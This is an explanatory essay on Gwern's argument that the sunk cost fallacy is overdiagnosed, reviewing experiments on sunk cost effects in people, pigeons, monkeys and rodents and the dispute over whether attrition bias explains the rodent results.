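# Gwern's "Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?" and the Rationality of Agents

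## The rule against sunk costs and Gwern's case that it is overused

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and that no present choice can recover. Economics textbooks teach the sunk cost rule, which says that such costs should not affect a decision. Someone deciding whether to finish a project or sit through a bad film should consider only the costs and benefits still to come. Psychologists have collected many cases in which people seem to break this rule. The more people have spent, the more they tend to persist, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. The better-known term, sunk cost fallacy, refers to the mistake of persisting because of what one has spent when another option has better prospects. Since 2012 the writer Gwern Branwen has argued that people diagnose this fallacy too often.

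### What the rule requires

The standard illustration comes from the economist Richard Thaler. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give this version of it. A man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12 and come along. As they get ready to leave, a blizzard begins. The winner looks out of the window and decides that the misery of the storm would outweigh the fun of the game. The friend wants to go anyway, so as not to waste the $12. (In Thaler's later telling, which Chicago Booth published, the game was basketball, both tickets were free and the two men stayed at home. His friend Jeffrey remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price.)

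Suppose the pleasure of the game is worth g dollars and the misery of the storm is equivalent to losing c dollars. The winner gets g − c by going and 0 by staying. The friend gets g − c − 12 by going and −12 by staying. The difference between going and staying is g − c for both men, because the friend's $12 is subtracted in either case. A storm bad enough to keep the winner at home should therefore keep the friend at home too, if they like football and mind the cold equally.

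Much of the later argument depends on that proviso. The exact rule is that an agent should choose the same way after any two histories that leave it with the same beliefs, options and values. This is narrower than "ignore the past", since it allows for an agent learning from past spending, or for that spending changing what the next dollar will buy. It also allows for differences in what people want. People who buy tickets tend to want to see the game more than people who win them, so a stadium full of paying fans, with the holders of free tickets at home, would not show that anyone had made a mistake. Arkes and Blumer dealt with this problem in their best-known experiment by varying the price of theater tickets at random.

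The rule can also favor continuing a project. In an example from Econlib, someone has put $500 into a project that is unlikely to return anything, but a further $10 would very likely bring a net profit of $5. The return would be under 1 percent of the total spent, but the rule favors spending the $10 because the return on that amount alone would be 50 percent.

The rule forbids anything only if the "values" in its exact statement concern what is still to come. If they may also include a wish not to have wasted $12, then the friend in the blizzard has different values from the winner and doesn't break the rule by going. Some philosophers dispute restricting values in this way.

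In its strongest form the textbook view hardly needs an argument. No choice can change what is already gone, and subtracting the same sum from every option leaves their order as it was. Arkes and Blumer treat the rule as an axiom of economic theory. A blog commenter whom Gwern quotes turned it into a practical test: pretend from time to time that you have just been teleported into your present situation, and decide from there. (The traveler has to arrive with everything the old self knew, or the test throws away information along with the sunk costs.)

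People break this rule even though it is simple. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and then a $50 ticket for a ski trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend, and the students could not return either ticket. According to the rule, they should all have chosen Wisconsin, but 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan. Taking economics courses did not weaken the effect in Arkes and Blumer's studies, which suggests that people don't make the error merely because they don't know the rule.

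Thaler uses prospect theory to explain how such a choice can arise in the blizzard case. In this theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that the pleasure of the game just makes up for the misery of the storm, so that the winner is indifferent about going. The friend has already lost $12, so the storm adds less pain for him than it would alone, while the game gives as much pleasure as ever. He goes because v(g) + v(−(c + 12)) is greater than v(−12), where v is felt value, g is the game and c is the cost of enduring the storm. This explanation depends on his still feeling the $12 as a loss. If he had written it off, he would be as indifferent as the winner.

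### The essay and its four claims

Gwern, who writes under a pseudonym, describes himself in *About Gwern* as a freelance American writer and researcher. He announced the first draft of *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* in February 2012 on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality, in a post titled *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?* The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid for much of the work. Gwern wrote that the money and access to an academic library had made the essay more comprehensive and let him release it months sooner. He has since revised it, and it now cites research from as late as 2017.

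The first of the essay's four claims is that large organizations probably do have a problem with sunk costs, though perhaps not one they can help. Gwern argues that a loss to a government is often no loss to the people running it. On his account, the politicians and officials behind the Concorde found it in their own interest at every stage to carry on. A rule strict enough to stop them might bring paralysis or institutional paranoia. One LessWrong reader answered that large organizations matter a good deal to modern life, so a problem there is significant. Gwern replied that this holds only if attacking sunk costs can move an organization to some better arrangement, and that otherwise they are "simply the price of doing business". That is a fair condition, but he had little evidence on whether organizations can meet it. He knew of two relevant studies and thought neither encouraging.

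His second claim, that animals do not have the problem, is the least qualified of the four. The third concerns children and adults, who do appear to honor sunk costs. Gwern thinks many of the apparent cases are better explained as part of a strategy for learning, since someone who keeps dropping projects halfway never finds out what they were worth. He also sees little evidence that the habit harms individuals. This wording is narrower than that of the 2012 announcement, which had "few clear indications sunk costs are genuine problems" without limiting the claim to individuals.

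Finally, Gwern claims that much of what people call sunk cost is "simple carelessness & thoughtlessness". In Gwern's example, someone doing spring cleaning throws out a checkered scarf after owning it for years. Perhaps the years of ownership had made it seem worth keeping, or perhaps the owner had never spent a few seconds asking whether the scarf was any good. A reader described the error as failing to re-plan at all, rather than miscalculating while re-planning.

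The difference is hard to see from outside because the same losing move can have several explanations, only one of which is the sunk cost fallacy. In an exchange about the board game Go, one player offered as a clear instance of the fallacy that beginners keep adding stones to a group that is already dead. Another objected that beginners do not realize the group is dead. The first player answered that many of them can recognize a dead group in an exercise but still fail to act on that knowledge in a game. Someone else asked whether the beginners were thinking "I don't want my stones to have been wasted", which would be the fallacy, or just strongly wanted to hold that corner of the board. Gwern guessed that they never consider what the opponent might do, which he considered closer to thoughtlessness.

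### Valid in the model, not always sound in the case

Gwern begins by accepting the textbook example. An agent has chosen option Y in earlier rounds, but now Y will return $6 and option X will return $10. Picking X leaves the agent $4 better off, and Gwern finds this as hard to dispute as inferring "B" from "A implies B" and "A".

He then borrows a distinction from logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "If the moon is made of cheese, the astronauts walked on cheese; the moon is made of cheese; so the astronauts walked on cheese" is valid but unsound, because the moon is not made of cheese. The charge of sunk cost fallacy likewise depends on a premise, that the option the agent passed over was the better one. That premise is stipulated in the sunk cost example, but in a real case the accuser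 has to establish it, and Gwern complains that accusers seldom do.

Several things can make it false. If switching from Y to X costs $5, the agent ends up a dollar better off by staying with Y. The $10 may be the average of a gamble, and a cautious agent can reasonably prefer a certain $6. Y may pay less now but more later, which a single-round model cannot show. Payoffs may also include things other than money. Gwern imagines that people weigh the $10 together with the contempt of a tribe that despises quitters, even where no such tribe exists. This helps explain why people persist, but it is a weaker justification for persisting, because someone who fears the contempt of a nonexistent tribe has misjudged the payoffs.

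Past investment can also change the options themselves, which even careful experimenters can easily miss. Arkes and Blumer told one group of students that they ran an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the work 90 percent done, a rival began selling a better and cheaper one. Forty-one of 48 students said the company should spend the last tenth of the funds. A second group had spent nothing and had to decide whether to put $1 million into such a plane, and only 10 of 60 said yes. Arkes and Blumer saw that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they ran the second question again with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But this version required people to spend ten times as much as the first group had left to spend. Neither version offered what the first group had, a $10 million plane for one more million. Finishing still looks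 like a poor idea, given the rival's product, and the gap between the groups is very large, but the experiment doesn't compare equal options after different histories, which is what the rule is about.

Gwern supports his general point with a parallel from another textbook rule, the advice to discount future rewards at a constant rate. The usual defense of this rule is that anyone who discounts differently can be exploited. The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives the example of an agent who sells its winter coat every spring and buys it back before the snow every winter, losing money each time to a trader who discounts at a constant rate. Gwern cites a 2009 paper by Farmer and Geanakoplos in which the advice fails when rates of return vary unpredictably, and hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then levels off, does better. He admits that other researchers have neither cited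 nor criticized the paper much. The parallel is only suggestive support for his view of sunk costs. It shows that a proof can depend on a simplifying assumption, but not whether the assumptions behind the sunk cost rule fail often enough to matter.

None of these complications contradicts the rule. Either the two histories have left the agent with different beliefs, options or values, in which case the rule does not require the same choice, or the accuser has got the payoffs wrong. The complications can also favour quitting, since the old project may be the riskier one or the one with hidden costs. So the argument shows that a charge of sunk cost fallacy needs evidence, not that people who persist are usually right to. Gwern also asks for evidence of harm. He notes that an all-you-can-eat buffet might lead to overeating and then to ill health, but that someone has to check whether it does.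 His own explanations for persistence need the same kind of evidence.

The blizzard story is a good test of them because it leaves them so little room. A LessWrong reader asked why a desire to learn would send anyone to a football game in a snowstorm, and why it would do so more strongly for someone who had paid. Gwern answered that the friend would find out what a game in a blizzard is like, and that answers to hypothetical questions support few conclusions. The point about hypotheticals has some force, but learning doesn't explain why paying would matter, since the man with the free ticket would learn just as much. If the story is as told, the friend who paid is making a mistake by going.

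### The dispute over the title

The sharpest objection on LessWrong concerned the title. One commenter answered the question of whether the sunk cost fallacy is a fallacy with "Yes, it is." The commenter argued that the mistake is to treat resources already spent as if they were a future cost of giving up, and that nothing about human beings could make that correct. The commenter said the existing title was like asking whether 7 + 6 = 16 is an arithmetic error and then explaining that people rarely count on their toes. The commenter allowed that whether people often make the mistake was a less trivial question, and thought the title should ask that instead. One of the suggested titles was "Sunk Costs—not a big deal".

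Gwern did not accept this. He wrote that people discuss the sunk cost fallacy "because they think it is real and serious," not because of a theorem about possible agents. If it turned out not to be serious, he thought he would be overturning a basic principle after all.

The critic has the stronger argument about definitions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Sunk cost fallacy* entry requires that past investment interfere with a decision "in deleterious ways", so anything that fits the definition is an error. The same is true of Gwern's own opening definition, in which an agent ignores the option with the highest return because it has often chosen another. But Gwern's question is a good one when it comes to how many real decisions fit these definitions, which the definitions can't settle. He also came close to conceding the principle. When a commenter said that there are better ways of making a credible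 commitment than a tendency to honor sunk costs, he replied, "For ideal agents, absolutely," and then asked about "things like humans".

The essay mainly argues that people misdiagnose the sunk cost fallacy, and it mostly accepts the rule against sunk costs. But Gwern also challenges the rule itself by suggesting that agents with limited knowledge and self-control may do better by giving some weight to what they have spent. He disagrees with the textbook view on whether animals are really free of the effect, how often people show it and how much it harms them, and whether a rational agent should ever consider sunk costs.

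## Whether animals honor sunk costs

Gwern's claim that animals do not have a sunk cost problem rests mainly on field biology and a few experiments from before 2000. Much of that work was about animal parents, which must repeatedly decide whether to keep feeding and defending their young.

### Parents and wasps

The biologist Robert Trivers (1972) argued in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* that a parent that had already invested heavily in its offspring would be less inclined to desert them, because it had more to lose. Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle (1976) objected in *Parental Investment, Mate Desertion and a Fallacy* that governments had used the same reasoning to justify paying for the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They argued that natural selection should favor parents that respond to how much more investment their young need and how likely the young are to survive,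 regardless of past investment.

Observing animals in the wild seldom shows whether they honor sunk costs. Older young have received more care, but they also need less further care before they can fend for themselves. A bird that honors sunk costs and one that considers only the future would therefore both defend nearly fledged chicks more fiercely than eggs.

In 1991, Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva used nursing mice to test whether mothers respond to past investment or to what they now stand to lose. They put a strange male into the cage eight days after the birth and measured how hard the mother fought him. One group of mothers had raised four pups from birth and another had raised eight. A third group had raised eight, but the experimenters removed four a few hours before the male arrived. In the fourth group, they removed four pups and returned them after ten minutes, to check that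 the disturbance alone did not change the mothers' behavior. If mothers respond to past investment, those that had cared for eight pups should fight hardest, however many they had left; otherwise, only the number of pups now in the nest should matter.

Mothers with eight pups at the time of the test fought harder than mothers with four. The two groups with four did not differ, although one had fed twice as many pups for a week. This is good evidence against a crude version of Trivers's idea, but it is less decisive about sunk costs in general, because the extra care had gone to pups that were no longer there. The mothers had not necessarily given any more care to the four that remained, whereas the friend in the blizzard has spent his $12 on the game he is thinking of skipping.

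A female digger wasp stocks a burrow with paralyzed katydids as food for her larva, and sometimes two females stock the same burrow without meeting. When they do meet, they fight. Dawkins and Jane Brockmann found in 1980 that how long a wasp fought depended on how many katydids she had brought herself, not on how many the burrow held. This looks like a sunk cost effect, since the winner keeps all the katydids, whoever brought them.

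Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton (1999), in *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects*, argued that in cases like this the investment was not truly sunk, because the katydids were still in the burrow and would go to the winner. Their argument explains why a wasp fights harder for a fuller burrow, but not why she ignores her rival's share. Dawkins and Brockmann had suggested that wasps may be unable to count what is in the burrow. If so, a wasp's own catch is her best estimate of what she is fighting for. She would then be using the past as information about the future, which the sunk cost rule allows.

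Arkes and Ayton found a similar explanation for each animal case they reviewed, and concluded that only humans commit the fallacy. They thought adults, unlike animals and young children, apply a learned rule against waste too broadly. The economist Felix Hoeffler later treated this difference between humans and animals as what an evolutionary explanation had to account for.

### Pigeons and monkeys that keep working

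Researchers then designed laboratory tasks in which quitting was clearly the better choice. In *The Sunk Cost Effect in Pigeons and Humans*, Anton Navarro and Edmund Fantino (2005) had pigeons peck a key for food. Food came after 10 pecks in half the trials, after 40 in a quarter, after 80 in an eighth and after 160 in an eighth, and the bird could abandon a trial at any time and start another. A new trial took 45 pecks on average. A bird that had pecked 10 times without being fed needed another 70 on average, so it should have quit, but pigeons often kept pecking.

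Gwern knew of the pigeon work from 2004 and 2005 but doubted, with some reason, that it showed the fallacy. The effect disappeared when the key changed color to signal that the prospects had worsened, or when persisting required many more pecks. Without such a signal, a pigeon that has lost count does not know that its prospects are worse. What it has learned about work and reward may also matter. Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy in Pigeons*, gave birds different histories of reward before letting them choose. In this preliminary test, they traced the choice that required more work to the experience that more work had brought more food.

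By 2016 there were enough such experiments for Paula Magalhães and K. Geoffrey White to review them in *The Sunk Cost Effect Across Species*. They rejected Arkes and Ayton's conclusion and argued that larger investments increase persistence in animals much as they do in people. If that is right, reputation and a learned rule against waste cannot fully explain the effect, even in humans.

Monkeys are an interesting test because in some other tasks they switch from a learned strategy to a better one more readily than people do. Watzek and Brosnan (2020), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, trained capuchins and rhesus macaques to keep a cursor on a moving target with a joystick. The monkey got a banana-flavored pellet after 1 second of tracking in half the trials, after 5 seconds in a quarter, and after 7 seconds in a quarter. If the monkey let the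 cursor slip off the target, the trial ended without a pellet and another began.

At the start of a trial, the average wait for a pellet was 3.5 seconds. If no pellet came after 1 second, the monkey still had 4 or 6 seconds to go, 5 on average, so it should have let go. A monkey that always quit at that point would have needed an average of only 2 seconds of tracking per pellet, because half the trials paid after 1 second.

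Thirteen capuchins and six macaques completed the training. Both species often kept going, but they were less likely to finish longer trials. The odds that a capuchin would finish were about 11 times lower on 5-second trials than on 1-second trials, and 19 times lower on 7-second trials. For macaques, the odds were only about 4 and 5.5 times lower. When the background changed color to show that a trial was a long one, both species quit more often, especially capuchins, but the effect remained. This goes further than the pigeon results, because not knowing how much work remained cannot explain all of the monkeys' persistence.

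The monkeys may have persisted for reasons other than the time they had already put in. They may have been slow to learn that the next trial would probably be short, which would fit with their quitting more as testing went on. Watzek and Brosnan's more direct evidence is that, with the same time left, a monkey was more likely to finish if it had already tracked for longer. But with 2 seconds left, a monkey has tracked for 5 seconds on a 7-second trial and only 3 on a 5-second trial, so it is more likely to have already quit the longer trial if it was tired or distracted.

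The most recent study to report the fallacy in animals is weaker evidence. In *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns*, Rosien, Fannin and colleagues (2025) put out trays of sandy cucumber slices for wild long-tailed macaques on Koram Island, Thailand, 15 meters from the sea. Some monkeys brushed the sand off by hand, and others carried the food to the water, which took 22 seconds on average. Rosien and colleagues calculated that a monkey washing its food would remove sand at the fastest overall rate by washing each slice for about 2.4 seconds. The monkeys washed for one and a half times that long, and Rosien and colleagues suggest that some of them were honoring the sunk cost of the walk.

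However, the monkeys overdid brushing by a factor of three, and brushing requires no walk. If the walk caused the excess, the washers should have overdone it more than the brushers. A strong dislike of sand explains both behaviors better, and Rosien and colleagues themselves suggest that the extra washing may benefit the monkeys by making their teeth last longer. Rosien and colleagues also make the useful point that hunger can make an animal look irrationally persistent in earlier experiments, whereas the monkeys on Koram were putting off eating food they already held.

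### Mice, rats and people waiting

The strongest claim for a sunk cost effect in animals comes from *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans* (2018), by Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues. Redish had already looked for the effect in *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012). In that study, rats ran around a circular path with three feeders, each with its own delay, and chose at each one whether to stay. The 2018 study used a richer version of this task and gave people a close equivalent.

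A mouse or rat runs a loop past four "restaurants", each serving a different flavor of food pellet, and has a limited time to collect as much as it can. At the entrance to each restaurant, called the offer zone, the pitch of a tone signals how long the animal would have to wait for the food, a random delay of 1 to 30 seconds. The animal can skip the offer and go on to the next restaurant, or it can step into the wait zone. The countdown starts only when it enters the wait zone. It can still leave before the countdown ends, but it then loses the offer and the time it has spent.

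People had 30 minutes to surf for four-second video clips of kittens, dancing, landscapes and bike accidents. A download bar replaced the tone and clicking replaced running, but the choices were the same.

Suppose an animal accepts a 15-second offer and waits 5 seconds, and on another lap accepts a 25-second offer at the same restaurant and waits 15. Both times it has 10 seconds left before it gets the same pellet, so if it ignored sunk costs, it would be equally likely to stay. Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and humans were all more likely to stay when they had already waited longer. Time spent hesitating in the offer zone had no such effect, even though it used up the same limited time. They took this to suggest that sunk costs begin to count only after a commitment.

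The human part of this evidence is thin because people rarely give up. In two later versions of the task, *Movie Row* and *Candy Row*, only 62 of 296 participants ever quit after committing themselves, according to *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*. The rodents quit more often, so they provide a better test. Mice also behave similarly when they invest effort. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, a 2021 study, mice often went back to a lever after the number of presses it required had risen beyond what the reward seemed worth to them, and then kept pressing until they got the reward.

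### Were the patient ones keener all along?

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argued that the restaurant results do not show a sunk cost effect. They imagine an economist whose favorite coffee shop has a long line. On some mornings she wants the coffee badly, and on others she gives up halfway. The mornings when she has already waited a long time are mostly mornings when she wanted it badly. Anyone who looks only at those mornings will think she stays because she has waited, when her desire for the coffee explains both the waiting and the staying. This is attrition bias, a distortion that arises when those who remain in a sample differ from those who dropped out.

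Their model makes the argument exact. The agent has a usual limit h, the longest wait it will normally accept at a given restaurant. On each visit its actual willingness to wait, W, starts at

W0 = h + noise

and it accepts an offer of O seconds if W0 > O. While it waits, W drifts up or down at random every second. After t seconds there are O − t seconds left, and the agent quits if W falls below that number. Nothing in these rules gives weight to time already spent. An agent with a given W and 10 seconds left behaves the same way however long it has been there.

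Ott and colleagues set h at 18 seconds and gave the noise a standard deviation of 5. The agent then accepts a 15-second offer when the noise is above −3, about 73 percent of the time, and a 25-second offer when the noise is above +7, about 8 percent of the time. Among accepted offers, the average starting willingness is about 20 seconds for the 15-second offers and 27 for the 25-second ones. Ignoring drift, an agent with 10 seconds left is therefore on average 17 seconds above its quitting point if it took the 25-second offer, and 10 seconds above it if it took the 15-second one. Drift widens this gap, because more of the trials in which willingness drifts down will have ended during the longer wait. Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials, with W drifting by a standard deviation of 3 seconds every second, and got the same pattern that Sweis and colleagues had taken as the mark of sunk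 costs.

It is unclear how rational this agent is, since its willingness can drift without any new information. Animals and people in these experiments accept a guaranteed reward and then walk away from it for no reason, which an idealized agent would not do. Whatever is wrong with this behavior, it is not the sunk cost fallacy.

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) replied in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* with their own simulations and more data from the same family of tasks. They changed the model so that the agent accepted every offer, which should have weakened the apparent sunk cost effect if it came from keener agents accepting longer offers. The attrition bias shrank, but the effect was at least as strong as before. Across 36 combinations of settings, they found no linear relation between the size of the bias and the size of the effect.

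This answer is weaker than it seems. An agent that is willing to wait only 18 seconds but accepts a 25-second offer is already below its quitting point, and it will almost always leave within the first second or two. When agents accept every offer, much of the selection therefore happens just after they enter instead of at the entrance. Redish and colleagues also measured attrition bias only by agents' starting willingness, although Ott and colleagues had said that drift in willingness produces the same distortion, because the agents whose willingness drifts down are the ones that leave.

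Redish and colleagues also argue that the model has a sensitivity to sunk costs built into it. The quitting point falls by a second for every second the agent waits, and W has no upper limit, so W can move further and further from the quitting point. When they fixed the quitting point and capped W, the effect vanished. They are right that these features produce the effect. But the quitting point is the time left, which a rational agent ought to consider, and it is the same 10 seconds in both of the cases being compared. The sunk cost fallacy requires a tendency to stay *because* time has gone by, and the model has no such tendency.

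Redish and colleagues' observations of real animals are more informative. In five of six data sets, the effect appeared mainly after bad deals, where the time left was still longer than the subject would usually accept for that reward. The exception was the human group in the 2018 study. Redish and colleagues infer that subjects have noticed a mistake and are reluctant to waste the time they have already spent on it. That explanation is plausible, but in their own simulation of the rival model, the effect also appeared mainly after bad deals, so this finding doesn't support one explanation over the other.

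The effect also depends on what subjects know and notice. Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021), in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, ran the video task online with two groups, of 259 and 280 people. One group had to click a yellow button each time it darkened, which happened every 7 to 10 seconds during the wait. The sunk cost effect disappeared in that group but remained among people in the other group who treated the delays as costs. Rats showed a smaller effect when they could predict the delay before arriving. Redish and colleagues take this to mean that time spent waiting affects subjects only if they keep track of it. It might also mean that distracted people stop reconsidering whether to wait. In Ott's model, an agent whose willingness to wait never fluctuates never quits, so it shows no effect either.

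The best evidence against the model is its poor fit to individual animals. Redish and colleagues used each rodent's choices to estimate how much its initial willingness varied, then checked whether the model could reproduce both the animal's sunk cost effect and its general tendency to quit. The model could not do both in any group of mice or rats. For 208 mice, it could match the size of the effect only by getting ordinary quitting badly wrong. The model is therefore missing something about the animals, which may be sensitivity to time spent. But Ott and colleagues had not claimed that their model explained everything. They showed that the pattern can arise without a sunk cost effect, which was all they needed to show.

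Past effort could also change the value of the reward itself. An animal that has been working or waiting has used energy, so the same pellet may be worth more to it than before. If so, its values have changed, and the sunk cost rule does not require it to act as it would have at the start. Redish and colleagues point out that hunger cannot explain why people wait for videos, or why time in the offer zone seems not to count.

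Gwern's essay does not cover this dispute. The "sunk cost bias" directory on his website lists papers from as late as 2025, including the 2005 pigeon study, but none of the newer work on rodents or monkeys. His claim that animals do not have the problem is now too strong, since several species persist when they would do better to quit. He could still turn out to be right about the cause.

Ott and colleagues have proposed an experiment that could settle that. While an animal is waiting, the experimenter replaces the countdown at a random moment with a new one of random length. The experimenter can then compare animals that face the same new countdown after different waits. In simulations, the apparent effect vanished for an agent that ignored time spent and appeared for one that became a little more willing to wait with each second that passed. The test assumes that the new offer makes the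 animal value the reward afresh. Otherwise, an animal that was unusually keen before the change may still be keen after it. A simpler version would drop the first offer and announce the delay only after a wait of random length. If the experimenter also kept the animals from leaving before the announcement, the early departure of less eager animals could not explain the result.

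## Whether people honor sunk costs, and what it costs them

Researchers have studied sunk costs far more in people than in animals, but much of their evidence comes from questions about imaginary money. Gwern accepts that the effect appears in people, but that doesn't settle whether it is a single bias or whether it does much harm.

### Theater tickets, ski trips and treasure

The best-known test with real money is Arkes and Blumer's theater experiment. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to the Ohio University Theater's ticket window for the 1982–83 season, randomly assigning each buyer to pay the full $15 or get a discount of $2 or $7. They excluded six people who had come as couples and used color-coded ticket stubs to track attendance by the other 54. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who got $2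 off and 3.29 for those who got $7 off. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

The result is fragile, even though prices were assigned at random. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were significant only in one-tailed tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. Over the whole season, price had no significant effect. The size of the discount also made almost no difference, although people who paid $8 had sunk much less than people who paid $13. An unexpected discount may also have changed people's beliefs about the future by making the plays seem less worth seeing.

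One of Arkes and Blumer's own follow-ups reveals a bigger problem with the ski trip question. In the original version, 54 percent of students chose Michigan, the more expensive trip. In the follow-up, students imagined that a radio station had offered them either trip for free, and 44 of 86, or 51 percent, still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether spending one's own money strengthens the effect. It also works as a control group, and it suggests that most of the students who chose Michigan in the original were responding to the trip's higher price, perhaps as a sign of quality, rather than to having paid it.

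Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) reported in *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* that the sunk cost effect was small and erratic in a computer game. Players paid to sail to an island, then decided how long to dig for treasure before paying to sail to another. Anyone who honors sunk costs would stay longer on an island that cost more to reach, but most players ignored the cost of the voyage.

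Other researchers have found a clearer effect with real rewards. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had participants work at a task to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Twenty-three percent kept the worse lottery. The researchers attributed about a third of this to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it.

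Reviews that pool many experiments find that, on average, sunk costs make people more inclined to persist. Wang and Keil (2005) combined 20 experiments and found a large effect, especially in decisions about information technology projects. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) found that sunk costs were one of several causes of escalation of commitment, or putting more resources into a failing course of action. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results published between 1976 and 2013 and found an average effect of 0.496 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, this means about 69 percent of people with a sunk cost are more inclined to persist than the average person without one.

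However, the results varied widely. A statistic measuring that variation was 1,337, when chance alone would have produced about 99. The effect weakened with time since the payment when people were choosing whether to use something they had already paid for, but it was stronger after a long delay when they were deciding whether to put more money into a project. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, so the average is a poor guide to how often people honor sunk costs in daily life.

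### A second helping of arithmetic

The newest experiments, reported in *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), concern mental effort. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to invest in imaginary projects by solving arithmetic problems. Before each problem, participants saw how hard it would be and whether the project had a 40, 50 or 60 percent chance of success. They expected to earn $1 for each success among five projects drawn at random. Some projects ended after one problem. Others required a second, with a new difficulty and chance of success, and participants could then continue or give up.

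Participants were much more willing to solve a second problem than a first. Bogdanov and colleagues' estimates imply that, for a typical participant facing a 50 percent chance of success, the share of projects accepted rose from about 75 to 93 percent in the laboratory and from about 62 to 93 percent online.

But the two choices did not offer the same prospects. Someone starting a project knew that it might require a second problem before it could pay, whereas someone at the second stage had only one problem left. Even a participant who ignored sunk costs would therefore have been more willing to invest at the second stage. Attrition bias may have widened the gap, because only participants who had agreed to the first problem saw the second. Bogdanov and colleagues accounted for some people being more willing than others, but each person's willingness may also vary from moment to moment. Someone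 who felt like doing arithmetic when a project began probably still felt like it a few seconds later. Both objections are inferences from the study's design, not findings of Bogdanov and colleagues.

A more informative comparison is between second-stage choices after an easy first problem and those after a hard one. On average, the amount of past effort made no difference to whether participants accepted the second problem. When the second problem was hard, participants were more likely to accept it if the first had been hard too. Online, an estimated 93 percent accepted it after a hard first problem and 86 percent after an easy one. When the second problem was easy, the difference was small and in the other direction, with an estimated 93 percent accepting after a hard first problem and 97 percent after an easy one. A general tendency to honor past effort should have raised acceptance after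 a hard first problem in both cases. Participants who had just solved a hard problem may have minded the next hard one less. Bogdanov and colleagues think it unlikely that growing confidence fully explains the result, partly because participants got no feedback on their answers.

### Children

Arkes and Ayton explain the sunk cost effect as a learned rule against waste, which requires that young children mostly not show it. They cited two studies in which the effect increased with age. The claim surprised Gwern and did not match his memories of childhood. A reader of *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?* complained that the essay seemed to contradict itself about children. Gwern replied that the essay quoted criticism of those two studies. The essay also listed five other studies, which found either that children do honor sunk costs or that people get better at avoiding the mistake over their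 lives.

Only research on children can settle how the sunk cost effect develops before adulthood. Roth and colleagues found that older adults were less prone to it than younger ones when deciding whether to use something they had paid for, but the effect could still grow during childhood and shrink later. Gwern has good reason to reject the claim that children are immune, but a decline among adults is not evidence against Arkes and Ayton's account of how the habit begins.

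### One bias or several

If honoring sunk costs is a single tendency, people who do it in one situation should be more likely to do it in another. Białek and Biesiada (2025), in *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes*, tested this with 395 people. Of these, 198 answered seven questions from Arkes and Blumer, and the other 197 answered a set of twelve, half of them new. The reliability of these sets, a measure of how consistently people respond across questions, ranged from 0.14 to 0.57. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Answers to the ski trip question were almost unrelated to answers about the radar-proof plane.

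Białek and Biesiada think the most likely explanation is that different questions bring out different motives, such as reluctance to accept a loss or a wish to look consistent. That would support Gwern's suspicion that people use one name for several things. Beliefs may also play a part. When Arkes and Blumer asked students for the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already spent $10 million gave an average of 41 percent, and those who had spent nothing gave 34 percent. Continuing because of an inflated forecast is a different mistake from continuing to avoid wasting money.

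But low reliability is weak evidence that several biases are involved. Two of the seven questions in Białek and Biesiada's first experiment are controls written by Arkes and Blumer, in which the company has not yet spent anything on the plane, so they cannot measure a response to sunk costs. Dropping them would not make the scale reliable, since they were among the questions most closely related to the rest. A yes to any of the plane questions may also reflect how much someone likes risky inventions. And a bias that affected everyone equally would produce no correlation between questions, because correlations depend on differences between people.

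Ronayne and colleagues concluded the opposite, that spending different kinds of resources contributes to a single underlying effect. Białek and Biesiada have shown that the usual questions are poor at identifying who is prone to honor sunk costs, but it is still unclear whether there is one bias or several.

### Harm to individuals

Honoring a sunk cost can be harmless, for example when the options are otherwise identical. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and could eat only one. Twenty-one of 89 chose the $5 dinner, two chose the $3 dinner and the rest had no preference.

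Some of the evidence in Gwern's essay is about whether the sunk cost effect exists outside the laboratory, not whether it does harm. Cohen and Dupas (2010), whose paper is also in his *‘sunk cost bias’ directory*, randomly varied the price at which Kenyan prenatal clinics sold bed nets that protect against malaria. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who had paid. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) found that price had no consistent effect on how much Zambian households used a water purifier, although Roth and colleagues point out that the purifier could be stored, which may have reduced the pressure to use it. In both studies, a sunk cost effect would have improved people's health by making them use the products more.

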